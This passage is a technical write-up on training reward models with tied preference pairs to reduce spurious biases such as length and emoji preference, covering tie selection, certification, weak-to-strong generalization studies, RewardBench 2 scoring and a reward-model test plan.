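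A weak labeller's ties are unlikely to be mostly of that harmless kind. If the labeller is biased towards long answers, it will pick the longer response with some confidence when that response is also better. It will see a tie when the shorter response is better by just enough to offset the other's extra length. Training on these ties teaches the reward model the same trade-off between length and accuracy. A weak labeller that can't detect some kind of error causes the damage in the third row, because its ties teach the reward model that such errors don't matter. It is therefore safer to leave out pairs that a weak labeller declines to rank than to enter them as ties, unless a better judge has checked them.

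A few false ties are tolerable. If the genuine ties in the example are mixed with false ones that differ only in accuracy, the ratio of the two weights stays better than it was with no ties until about 26% of the ties are false. If the better response in the false ties is always the shorter one, the limit is about 18%. These limits depend on the invented numbers, but they suggest that the share of false ties matters more than whether each tie is exact. Simulations by Moya and colleagues support the idea that ties need not be exact. Ties still shifted weight to the relevant features when the tied responses differed slightly in those features and much more in spurious ones, with a variance ratio of 1 to 50.

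### Tests on a neural network and a hotel task

Moya and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears in neural networks, which don't have fixed features. They simulated responses with a hidden quality score, ten relevant features that reflected it imperfectly, and a set of spurious features that also correlated with it. One spurious feature tracked quality with far less noise than the relevant features did, which made it an easy shortcut. A fixed random network scrambled all the features together, and a small neural network, serving as the reward model, learned from preference pairs to score the scrambled responses.

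They then reversed the spurious correlations, so that features that had accompanied good responses now accompanied bad ones. The network trained only on clear preferences ranked about 25% of the new pairs correctly, well below chance. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs left this figure almost unchanged. When ties made up 25% of the training set, accuracy rose to about 70%. Ties made little difference in small training sets, where ordinary estimation error dominated, and helped more as the data grew. They did not reduce accuracy on pairs like those in the training data.

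The second test used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, to choose the better of two hotels. Which hotel was better depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. The descriptions also gave seven details that did not affect the answer, such as the street number, the building's age and the size of the lobby. In the 5,000 training pairs, these details were almost perfectly correlated with quality.

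In "informative" ties, the two hotels were nearly equal in quality, but one had the most impressive irrelevant details and the other had the least impressive. In the other ties, the irrelevant details followed the hotels' quality, so the details differed little between the two hotels. Each kind of tie made up 30% of the training set in a separate run.

| Training data | Details go with quality | Details unrelated to quality | Details reversed |
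|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With other ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

Informative ties raised accuracy under reversed details from 64% to 87%, and uninformative ties raised it to 77%, with little or no loss of accuracy on familiar pairs. The two kinds did about equally well when the details were unrelated to quality, so the extra contrast in informative ties mattered mainly under full reversal. In a separate series of runs, a 10% share of ties raised accuracy under reversal by 11.4 points, about half of the 22.3 points gained with a 50% share.

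Part of the improvement might come from extra data. The runs with ties kept all 5,000 clear pairs and added about 2,140 ties, so they had 43% more pairs. Both kinds of tie added the same number, so quantity can't explain the 10-point gap between them. It could explain some of the 13 points that the less informative ties gained over clear pairs alone. The neural network's flat 25% suggests that more clear pairs wouldn't have helped, but that was a different model on a different task. A run with 2,140 additional clear pairs would have settled the question.

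The task is also far simpler than judging an assistant's answers. Its designers knew the true quality of every hotel and which details were irrelevant, and they varied those same details in the ties and in the test. Whether a hotel was renovated last year counts as irrelevant only because the scoring rule ignores it, though many real guests would care. Length bias and flattery are harder cases, since a longer answer is sometimes better and no scoring rule determines when. The results show that a small language model can learn from ties to ignore specified details, but not that it would do so if people or weak models declared the ties.

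### Choosing the most useful ties

In October 2026, *Selective Tie Learning* examined which ties to use. The balanced loss pulls a tied pair's margin towards zero, so ties help where the model still has an unwarranted preference and have no effect where it already gives both responses the same reward. For example, if emojis don't affect a model's rewards, training it on a thousand ties between answers with and without emojis won't change it.

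The most thorough selection method in the paper ranks ties by influence, an estimate of how much the model's reliance on spurious features would fall if training gave the tie a little weight. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the clear preferences alone.
2. Measure its reliance on spurious features, as the average squared margin on a separate set of ties. A model that ignored those features would score zero.
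3. For each candidate tie, calculate the direction in which training on it would push the model.
4. Adjust this push for the resistance of the clear preferences, which pull the model back towards its current state.
5. Rank the ties by how much the adjusted push would reduce the reliance measured in step 2.

A tie's influence therefore depends on both how strongly it changes the model and in which direction. Some ties have a negative influence, meaning that reliance on spurious features is higher once the rest of the model has readjusted to the clear preferences. In a linear simulation, Moya and colleagues tested their influence estimates by adding each of 500 ties separately and retraining the model each time. The estimates had the right sign for 99.8% of the ties, and every tie estimated to be harmful did increase reliance on spurious features.

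Calculating influence for a language model takes a lot of computation, because steps 3 and 4 involve millions of parameters. Ranking ties by the absolute size of the model's current margin takes less, because it requires only the probabilities that the trained model and its reference copy give to each response. A large margin guarantees a strong push. If the ties' spurious differences follow a bell curve with the same shape as those in the training data, a large margin also predicts that the push is in a good direction, and Moya and colleagues prove that no other ranking based on margins alone does better on average.

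The experimenters compared both methods with picking ties at random. In the hotel task, a variant of the earlier one, the model had to write out the better hotel's profile. The emoji task used real pairs of safe and unsafe responses from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and the safe response was always the preferred one. They inserted blue diamonds into the responses, nearly always more in the safe one. Each tie paired a safe response containing diamonds with the same response without them.

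| Task | Model in training | Ties chosen by margin | Random ties for similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated features | Linear policy | 100 | About 300 |
| Scrambled features | Small neural reward model | 500 | Over 1,500 |
| Hotels | Llama-3.2-1B policy | 300 | Over 750 |
| Emojis | Llama-3.2-1B policy | 500 | Over 750 |

When the spurious correlations were reversed, models trained with 500 ties selected by margin reached 92.1% accuracy on hotels, against 74.6% with 500 random ties, and 68.4% on emojis, against 59.3%. Margin selection did about as well as influence selection on most tasks and better on emojis, so there is little reason so far to use influence selection, which takes more compute. Selected ties also did better than random ones in a single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, but the results were erratic, with accuracy on hotels falling from 55.7% with 300 selected ties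 to 46.0% with 400.

A model that had learned to penalise emojis would do very well on the reversed test, where the unsafe response has more of them. Moya and colleagues therefore also tested the models on pairs where emojis were unrelated to safety, so favouring or penalising them could only lower accuracy. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 71.1% without ties to 81.3% with 500 selected ties, which suggests that the ties removed much of the reliance on emojis rather than merely reversing it. Accuracy on pairs like the training data fell from 96.1% to 92.6% with all 2,000 ties, because emojis did predict the winner there and the model no longer relied on them as much.

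Selecting ties reduces the amount of training, but not the work of making the ties. On each language-model task, the selection methods first had to score a pool of 2,000 ties. All of these were genuine ties because a program had changed only the irrelevant details.

Selecting ties from a less reliable pool could do harm. In the two-feature example, the model trained without ties has a margin of about 0.09 on a typical genuine tie (0.064 × 1.41) and 0.32 on a false tie where the responses differ in accuracy (0.224 × 1.41), so ranking by margin would put the false ties first. In general, a large margin on a supposed tie means either that the model is biased or that it has detected a difference the labeller missed, and ranking by margin doesn't distinguish the two. Influence might, but only if the ties in step 2 are genuine.

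### Slight preferences and opposing pairs

When two responses are nearly equal, a trainer could ask a careful judge which is slightly better and train on the answer. If the judge is right, this works better than labelling the pair a tie. Suppose 30% of the pairs in the two-feature example are nearly equal, and the better response is always ahead by 0.1 in accuracy and is the longer one half the time. The weights are then 0.324 for accuracy and almost exactly zero for length, both better than with ties.

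But 0.1 is only about a twelfth of the typical difference in accuracy between two responses in the example. When the difference is that small, most judges are guessing, and their guesses are biased. If the judge sees no difference in quality and picks the longer response 60% of the time, the weight on length rises to 0.175, nearly three times what it was without the extra pairs, and the weight on accuracy falls to 0.150. Picking the longer response just over 52% of the time is enough to cancel the whole benefit of the extra pairs. The risk is not limited to this example, though the example is unusually sensitive because the average differences in its clear preferences are also small.

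Another option is to build pairs that oppose a known bias, such as a short, accurate answer that beats a long, inaccurate one. Suppose the winner is shorter and more accurate, with a squared difference of 2 in each feature. In the example, making such pairs 1.4% of the training set would remove the weight on length, whereas 30% ties would only halve it. The opposing pairs would also strengthen the weight on accuracy.

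However, they are easy to overdo. When they make up 5% of the training set, the weight on length becomes −0.12, so the model penalizes length about twice as strongly as it originally rewarded it. An assistant trained on its scores would leave out things that users need. Ties don't have this problem, because their gradient shrinks as the margin approaches zero and reverses if the margin crosses zero.

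Opposing pairs also work only for a bias that the trainer has identified, whereas ties can reduce the weight on any feature that differs between equally good responses, including features nobody has thought of. When a trainer knows of one strong bias and can verify which response is better, adding a few opposing pairs is probably the most efficient remedy, provided the trainer tests frequently for overcorrection. Ties suit biases that are numerous or unknown. No published experiment compares the three kinds of data on the same task, so the choice rests on this reasoning for now.

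### Making and checking ties

The hardest part of training on ties is confirming that two responses are equally good. The experiments avoided this by using a program to produce responses of known quality. With ordinary prompts, a person has to do the confirming, and a trainer should plan the work around that person's limits.

1. Start from a good response and change only the feature in question. A program can delete emojis or turn a bulleted list into prose. Length is harder, because, as in *JudgmentBench*, rewriting a text to a word count may change its quality. A strong model can add or remove repetition under instructions to keep every claim. For features that nobody has named, ask it to change the tone, layout and phrasing together while preserving the content.

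2. Keep some natural ties from the labelling form as well, since edited pairs cover only the changes that the editor thought of. Leave out "cannot judge" answers and pairs that a weak labeller merely declined. Pairing responses written for other prompts is a less certain shortcut. An earlier method called RRM labels such pairs ties on the grounds that neither response answers the prompt. Moya and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't cover these pairs, because the two responses usually differ in content too.

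3. Have someone other than the editor and the weak labeller certify that the responses are equal. For mathematics and code, run the tests and check the reasoning, since two correct final answers may rest on different work. For factual or professional topics, use a person who knows the subject well enough to catch the errors that the weak labeller misses. For tone and layout, two ordinary readers who judge separately will do. The certifier shouldn't know which response is the original, and should answer a concrete question, such as whether a user who received one response would lose anything found in the other.

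4. Test the certifier with planted mistakes, as in the collection procedure. If the certifier catches 70% of them and rejects 5% of the real candidates for hidden differences, the true share of false ties before rejection is nearer 7%, and about 2% will remain afterwards. A strong model can certify large numbers of pairs if it passes the same test, but it may share the trained model's biases, so an expert should recheck a sample of about 200. Ten false ties in that sample would mean a rate of 5%, and possibly as much as 9%.

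5. Look at what the rejected pairs have in common. If the shorter version usually lost because the editor had cut useful detail, the accepted pairs probably contain milder cases of the same fault, and the editing instructions need work.

6. Train a model on the clear preferences and rank the accepted ties by the size of its margin. Have an expert recheck the highest-ranked ones before using them, because false ties will collect there. Then enter the ties with balanced labels, starting at about 10% of the training set.

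7. Retrain from the original starting point instead of continuing from the model used for ranking. In the hotel task, continuing gave 80.2% accuracy under reversal with 2,000 ties, against 95.3% for a fresh start, and left the model more sensitive to the irrelevant details than it had been without ties. Continuing did better with only 100 ties, so a very small correction may be an exception.

8. Compare the result with a model that received the same number of extra clear pairs in place of the ties. Test both on pairs where the feature goes with quality, where it is unrelated and where it is reversed. Include pairs that differ only by a subtle error. If accuracy on those falls after the ties go in, some of the ties were false, and the certifier has the same blind spot as the labeller.

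The quality of certification also limits how much bias ties can remove. If a confident tone sways even the expert a little, some certified ties will match a confident answer with a plainer one that is slightly more accurate, and training on them will preserve that much of the bias. A more careful certifier leaves less bias, so a limited budget is better spent on a few hundred well-checked ties than on thousands of unverified ones.

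## Testing the reward model on new tasks and models

Pairs held back from the training dataset test a reward model on new prompts and little else. The same labellers judged them under the same instructions, and the same models wrote the responses. In use, the reward model will score an assistant whose responses change throughout training. A fuller test can change four things:

- the prompts, while keeping the same source and kind of task
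- the dataset, so that the labellers followed different rules
- the model that wrote the responses
- the model in training, by using a larger one or one from another family

If accuracy falls, the remedy depends on what changed. If the reward model fails on a new assistant's responses, the trainer can label some of them. But if two datasets were labelled by different standards for a good answer, more labels from the first won't help the reward model learn the standards used in the second.

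Two studies trained separate reward models on a weaker model's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) varied the size of the student model, and *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested student models on datasets they had not trained on. Two others trained policies. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) used weak models to label unfamiliar kinds of pairs, and *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) counted confident errors on pairs where the weak model was uncertain. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a public test for finished reward models.

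| Study | Model tested | New dataset or rules | Responses from other models | Size or family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Reward models | No | No | Many sizes, one family |
| Le and colleagues | Reward models | Yes | Yes, but never separately | Two families, one size of student in each |
| Malik and colleagues | Reward models | Yes | Yes, from 20 models | Over 100 reward models |
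| Jeon and colleagues, preference tests | Policies | Between the labeller's training data and the student's | Not separately | One pair of sizes |
| Osooli and colleagues | Policies | No | No | One family |

All five used new prompts, but none compared a reward model trained on declared ties with one trained without them. They mostly show how to run such a test and what can go wrong.

### Scoring when the test labels include ties

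Suppose a test set has 100 pairs, of which 70 have a clear winner and 30 are ties, and the reward model ranks 56 of the 70 correctly. Leaving out the ties gives an accuracy of 56/70, or 80%. Counting each tie as half correct gives (56 + 15)/100, or 71%.

Giving half credit for ties adds no information about the model. A reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so every model gets the same 15 points from the tied pairs, whether its margins on them are small or large. The total score also depends on how many ties the test contains. If half the pairs were ties, a model that ranked 80% of the clear pairs correctly would score 65%.

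To give credit for small margins on ties, the tester can set a threshold t and count a pair as a predicted tie whenever the margin d lies between −t and t. The first model in the table is the one above. Its threshold correctly identifies 20 of the 30 ties but also classifies 10 clear pairs as ties, including 6 that the model had ranked correctly. The second model ranks 60 of the clear pairs correctly but has large margins on many ties. Its threshold correctly identifies 8 ties but turns 3 correct rankings into predicted ties.

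| Scoring rule | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Ties excluded | 80% | 86% |
| Half credit for ties | 71% | 75% |
| Threshold, three possible answers | 70% | 65% |

The second model is better for choosing between two responses when one really is better. The first may be the safer choice for reinforcement learning, where margin size also matters.

The threshold must be chosen on a separate set of pairs, because choosing the value that works best on the test pairs would inflate the result. Each model also needs its own threshold, because the scale of the margins depends on the loss. Deriving the threshold from a tie model's formula instead is unreliable. Under Rao-Kupper with ν = 3, a tie is the most probable answer when the margin is within 0.85 of zero, but with ν = 1.65, the value in TODO, a tie is never the most probable answer, even at a margin of zero.

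It helps to report accuracy on a new dataset twice, once with the old threshold and once with a threshold refitted on other pairs from that dataset. If refitting restores the accuracy, the model still separates close pairs from clear ones, and only the scale of its margins has changed.

Another measure needs no threshold. It compares a randomly chosen clear pair with a randomly chosen tied pair, and the model passes if its margin in favour of the clear pair's better response is larger than its absolute margin on the tied pair. A model with random margins, drawn from the same distribution symmetric around zero for both kinds of pair, would pass 25% of the time.

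All of these scores treat the test ties as correct. If a tie is false, a reward model that detects the real difference loses credit. Only ties that have passed a check such as the certification in the previous section should count, and "cannot judge" answers should be excluded.

### Several right answers in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues included a test of this kind in RewardBench 2. Its Ties subset has 102 prompts with several correct answers each, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". They wrote the examples with help from AI models and checked them by hand.

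The subset's score combines two tests. The first checks whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The second checks whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

Suppose one reward model gives red 3.2, green 3.0, brown 1.0 and pink 0.5. It passes both tests, because it separates right answers from wrong ones by at least 2.0 and the two right answers by only 0.2. A second model gives them 6.0, 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0. It also scores both rainbow colours highest, but an assistant trained against it would learn to say "red" every time, because changing green to red would gain 3.0, while changing a wrong answer, brown, to a right one, green, would gain only 0.5.

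These scores, out of 100, are from the 2025 paper:

| Model | Average over all six domains | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 76.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.4 | 72.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 75.5 | 67.4 |

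The model with the best average scores well below the leader on ties, so a trainer who cares about evenly matched answers should look at the separate score for ties. Larger models do better within each family, although with 102 prompts a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

Malik and colleagues trained the two Allen Institute models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on pairs with a winner. The larger one scored 88.3, so a reward model can do well on this subset without training on ties, at least on short questions with checkable answers. The subset doesn't cover the harder case of two essays of equal quality but different length.

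### A good benchmark score and a different assistant

In the other five domains of RewardBench 2, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the benchmark's prompts are real user requests that had not been published before. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

Malik and colleagues then checked whether the scores predict how useful a reward model is. In one experiment, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses that Tulu 3 8B, an openly available language model, wrote to each question from seven standard tests. A reward model's average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its picks. The Ties score was less predictive than most of the others, which they say is because the seven tests don't require that skill.

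Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Seventeen of the reward models were used to train Tulu 3 8B, which started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. DPO on the same preference data had raised that average to 60.3. Reward models that were at least decent and built from the same line of models as Tulu all brought it to roughly the DPO level, though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. But several of the top-scoring reward models, which were built from a different version of Llama, often failed to improve Tulu at all. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning.

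A high score on other models' responses is therefore not enough for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the method behind a good reward model to one's own base model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. So a comparison of ways to train on ties should end with a test on the assistant that the reward model is meant for. The benchmark's responses also come from models available in 2025 or earlier, and a current assistant may make subtler mistakes.

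### Weak labels for a strong reward model

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They put a small model in the place of the people and a large one in the place of the more capable system. The procedure, now the standard one for such experiments, has three steps:

1. Train a small model on reference labels, then have it label new examples. These are the weak labels.
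2. Train a large model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on reference labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

They summarised each result as the share of the gap recovered:

share = (student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

If the weak model is right on 60% of test examples, the ceiling on 70% and the student on 65%, the student recovers 50% of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling. A student that copied the weak model, including its mistakes, would recover 0%.

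The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the computation used to pretrain them varied by seven orders of magnitude. Students almost always beat the models that labelled their data, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Over 20% even with very weak labellers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
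| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest labellers, and over 40% in some cases where the two models were close in size |
| Preference data for ChatGPT's reward models | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Burns and colleagues leave open why the result on reward models was poor, but their experiments offer some clues. When the student was much larger than the labeller, its accuracy rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once, because it had begun to learn the labeller's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked raised the share by about 5 percentage points, but finding that peak requires reference labels, which the student is supposed to do without.

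The second clue is what the student already knows. Weak labels work best when the large model already represents the concept being labelled, such as whether a review is positive. It may represent less clearly which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues first trained the student, without labels, to predict the text of both the good and bad responses in the preference dataset. This raised the share by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when measured against a ceiling model given the same extra training. With ideal stopping as well, the share reached 30% to 40%.

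Random noise in the human test labels can't account for the difference. If a fraction e of the test labels is wrong at random, every accuracy moves towards 50% and every difference between two accuracies shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. The numerator and denominator of the share shrink equally, so the share stays the same. Consistent habits of the human labellers could matter more, because the ceiling model learns them directly, while the student is exposed only to those that a small model has picked up.

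### How the share of the gap misleads

The share is hard to interpret when the weak model's score is close to the ceiling. If the weak model scores 70.0%, the ceiling is 70.1% and the student scores 71.5%, the share is 1.5/0.1, or 1,500%, for a gain of 1.5 percentage points.

This happened in one of Le and colleagues' experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the weak model scored 87.97%, the ceiling 88.05% and the student 89.20%. The student's gain over the weak model was 1,537.5% of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling. The test set had 1,222 pairs, so that gap was a single pair.

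The formula can also give a high share to a student that does worse than the weak model. On another dataset in the same study, the weak model scored 59.43% and the large model trained on reference labels scored 58.40%. A student that scored 56.82% would have a share of 253%, because the fraction's numerator and denominator are both negative. Le and colleagues avoid this by using the share only on the dataset the models trained on. The three accuracies are always more informative than the share, so any report of the share should include them.

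The ceiling is also not a real upper limit. Students trained in the ordinary way scored above it on their own dataset in 5 of Le and colleagues' 12 settings. One possible reason is that soft labels are less noisy, as they were in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

### From one preference dataset to another

Le and colleagues tested whether a student's gains carry over to a dataset that neither the student nor its labeller has seen. They used three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Llama-3.2-1B labelled data for Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-1.7B labelled data for Qwen3-8B. All four were separate reward models.

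For each dataset, the small model was trained on half of the training pairs with their original labels. It then gave each pair in the other half a soft label, and the student was trained on those pairs. Each student was evaluated on the test sets of its own dataset and the other two in its category, which gives 24 transfers between datasets.

The home gain is the student's accuracy minus the weak model's on the dataset both trained on, and the transfer gain is the same difference on a new dataset. The net transfer score is the transfer gain minus any home loss. For example, a student that beats the weak model by 4 points on a new dataset but trails it by 3 on the home dataset has a net score of 1.

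| Student and training data | Home gain | New dataset | Transfer gain | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | +1.7 | Anthropic Helpful | +1.5 | 54.4% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | +1.7 | Anthropic Helpful | +0.6 | 62.7% |
| Llama, Anthropic Harmless | +3.1 | RAIL | 0.0 | 88.5% |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | −0.4 | HelpSteer3 | +3.6 | 70.8% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | −3.1 | Anthropic Helpful | −0.04 | 59.4% |

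A student's gain on the dataset it was trained on poorly predicted its gain in transfer. The Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its ceiling on that dataset but did no better than its labeller on RAIL. A variant that encourages students to be confident did worse in some cases. With Qwen trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, it produced the 1,537.5% share but scored 0.39 points below the weak model when tested on Anthropic Harmless.

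But only one of the 24 transfers left a student trained in the ordinary way below its labeller, by 0.04 points. The more serious problem is low accuracy. The first student in the table improved on its labeller by 1.5 points but was still right only 54.4% of the time, little better than chance. A model trained directly on Anthropic Helpful was right 72.6% of the time.

Weak labels explain only a small part of that shortfall. Averaged over the 24 transfers, a student was 6.37 points less accurate than a large model trained on reference labels from the new dataset. A large model trained on reference labels from the old dataset was 5.22 points less accurate than that same model, and replacing the old dataset's reference labels with weak ones accounted for the remaining 1.15 points. These figures suggest that a trainer who expects unfamiliar tasks has more to gain from collecting varied pairs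 than from improving the labels on one narrow dataset.

Le and colleagues note that the prompts, responses and labelling rules all changed together, so nobody can tell which caused the drop. Their statistics also show that the preferred response was longer in 56% to 59% of pairs in each helpfulness dataset, but in only 34% to 43% in each harmlessness dataset. Every transfer stayed within one category, so a reward model that had learned to favour or penalise length would have kept its advantage, and the test would not have exposed the error. Moya and colleagues' hotel test, which reversed the irrelevant details, checks for that kind of error much more strictly.

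### Keeping the student close to its starting point

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset's weak labels overwrites useful things the large model knew before. Their remedy, ANCHOR, adds a penalty to the loss:

L = L_weak + λ [D(A) + D(B)]

L_weak is the usual loss on the soft label. D is the average squared difference between the last-layer internal states of the student and a frozen copy of the original model when both process the same response. The constant λ, set to 0.0001, controls the strength of the penalty. ANCHOR therefore limits changes in the states from which the reward model computes its score. DPO's reference copy has a similar purpose, but it limits changes in the probabilities of responses.

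In the paper's count, ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. The count is less impressive than it sounds because it can include the same result twice. The transfer gain and the net transfer score are used in 24 comparisons each, and they are identical for any student that loses no accuracy on its original dataset. According to the accuracies in the paper's appendix, ANCHOR beat ordinary training on 17 of the 24 transfers and reduced the average shortfall on new datasets from 6.37 points to 5.45.

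Some individual gains were much larger. With Llama trained on HelpSteer3, the transfer gain on Anthropic Helpful rose from 1.5 to 8.2 points. Stopping training early or limiting the number of trainable parameters helped less than ANCHOR. Penalising changes in the model's parameters did better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback but much worse on Anthropic Helpful.

ANCHOR also produced the clearest failure: on Anthropic Helpful, Qwen trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.82%, 2.6 points below its weak labeller. The large model trained on reference labels also scored below the labeller there, so weak labels can't be the whole cause. Le and colleagues suggest that the two datasets reward different things.

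The study provides only limited evidence about ties. Soft labels near 0.5 act as balanced ties, so every student trained on something like ties whenever its labeller was unsure. But Le and colleagues trained no students on forced labels for comparison, and no labeller could declare a tie. Before training, they also removed pairs whose responses had equal scores, which were the pairs most likely to deserve a label near 0.5. It is therefore still unknown whether declared ties improve transfer between datasets.

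### Labelling unfamiliar pairs

A weak labeller may also have to judge pairs unlike any it trained on, as when a trainer reuses last year's labeller for a new product. Jeon and colleagues studied this kind of shift. In their image experiments, when a labeller trained on clean photographs had to label distorted ones, the student ended up less accurate than the labeller for 11 of 19 types of distortion.

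Preferences held up better. A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters learned from pairs about helpfulness, then labelled pairs about harmlessness for a 7-billion-parameter student, which trained with a form of DPO. GPT-4o judged the finished policies:

| Policy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Weak model | 59.8% |
| Student, one labeller | 61.4% |
| Student, average of three labellers | 62.7% |
| Student, weighted labellers (RAVEN) | 64.0% |
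| Student, reference labels | 67.0% |

With one labeller that had not trained on harmlessness, the student recovered 22% of the gap, almost the same as the 23% it recovered when the labeller had. The two figures are not quite comparable because the unfamiliar setting had three times as many training pairs.

RAVEN, the method in the fourth row, uses three weak labellers that differ only in the random numbers used to train them. The student first learns from pairs on which all three agree. Training then adjusts how much weight each labeller gets. In the image tests, the most accurate labeller usually ended up with the most weight, although the method was never given the correct labels.

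Jeon and colleagues also found that copies of the same labeller varied much more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. This variation could help a trainer who lets labellers decline pairs. If three copies often contradict each other on a new kind of prompt, they are probably guessing, even if each copy is confident. Comparing copies would not reveal errors that all three share.

### Confident errors where the labeller was unsure

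A weak labeller that gives a pair a probability near one half would probably have labelled it a tie if ties were allowed. To see how the strong model handles such pairs, Osooli and colleagues looked at all the held-out pairs it got wrong. They calculated the share in which the strong model gave the right answer a probability below 25% while the weak model gave that answer a probability between 25% and 75%. They call this share blind-spot deception, although it measures only confident error and involves no intent to deceive.

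The experiments covered four ways of training the two models on each of two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. When the strong model imitated the responses that the weak model preferred, between 0.2% and 4.0% of its errors were of this kind. When it was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained on the weak labels, between 1.9% and 45.7% were.

The share was highest where the strong model's confidence varied most from pair to pair, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight settings. Osooli and colleagues suggest using this variance as an early warning, but they call the evidence exploratory because it comes from only eight settings, all with Llama models. Part of the correlation also follows from how the measure is defined, since a model whose probabilities all lie near one half can't make confident errors.

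Training on ties where the weak model has no preference might reduce such errors, but the study didn't try this. It counted the errors in policies, using the probability each policy gives to the two responses, but they are also easy to count in a reward model from its margins.

### A minimum test plan

The plan is to compare a reward model trained on ties with one trained on the same pairs without them. This comparison needs four test sets, each with about 500 clear pairs and 150 certified ties.

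1. **Train the models.** Use the same clear pairs for both, and add a third model that gets extra clear pairs in place of the ties. Train each with three random seeds. If a weak model supplied the labels, also train a ceiling model on reference labels.

2. **Hold back pairs from the training source.** This set measures the effect of new prompts alone. Use a further 200 pairs from the same source to fit each model's threshold, and leave them out of the test.

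3. **Change only the responses.** Take the prompts from the second step, have the current assistant and at least one newer model answer them, and give the pairs to the same labellers under the same instructions.

4. **Change the dataset.** Pick one in which the preferred response is usually the shorter one if it is usually the longer one in training. If accuracy falls, have the original labellers judge 300 of these pairs again under the original rules. If the reward model agrees with the new labels, the two datasets' rules differ and the model is doing what its labellers taught it. If it doesn't, the prompts or the responses are the problem.

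5. **Reverse a feature that shouldn't matter.** Use the reversed pairs and the subtle-error pairs described in the previous section.

6. **Score clear pairs and ties separately.** Compare two models by the pairs on which they disagree. If they disagree on 60 of 500 clear pairs and the model trained on ties is right on 40 of these, it is ahead by 4 points, and chance would rarely give it more than 38. For the ties, use the threshold or the comparison between clear and tied margins. Report the weak labeller's and the ceiling's accuracy beside the student's.

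7. **Count confident errors where the labeller was unsure.** Have the weak labeller score the test pairs too. Among clear pairs to which it gives between 25% and 75%, count those where the reward model gives the better response less than 25%. Divide by the number of such pairs, not by the number of errors, so that a model with few errors doesn't look worse.

8. **Repeat with another model.** Train the two main versions again from a larger model or one from another family. A benefit that appears with only one base model may not survive the next upgrade.

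9. **Use the reward model on the assistant.** Have each version pick the best of 16 responses to a few hundred prompts, and ask people to compare the picks without knowing which version made them. Then run a short stretch of reinforcement learning with each version and compare the assistants in the same way. Check whether the answers have become longer or more alike. If the model trained on ties wins on held-back pairs but not here, the simpler model is the better choice.
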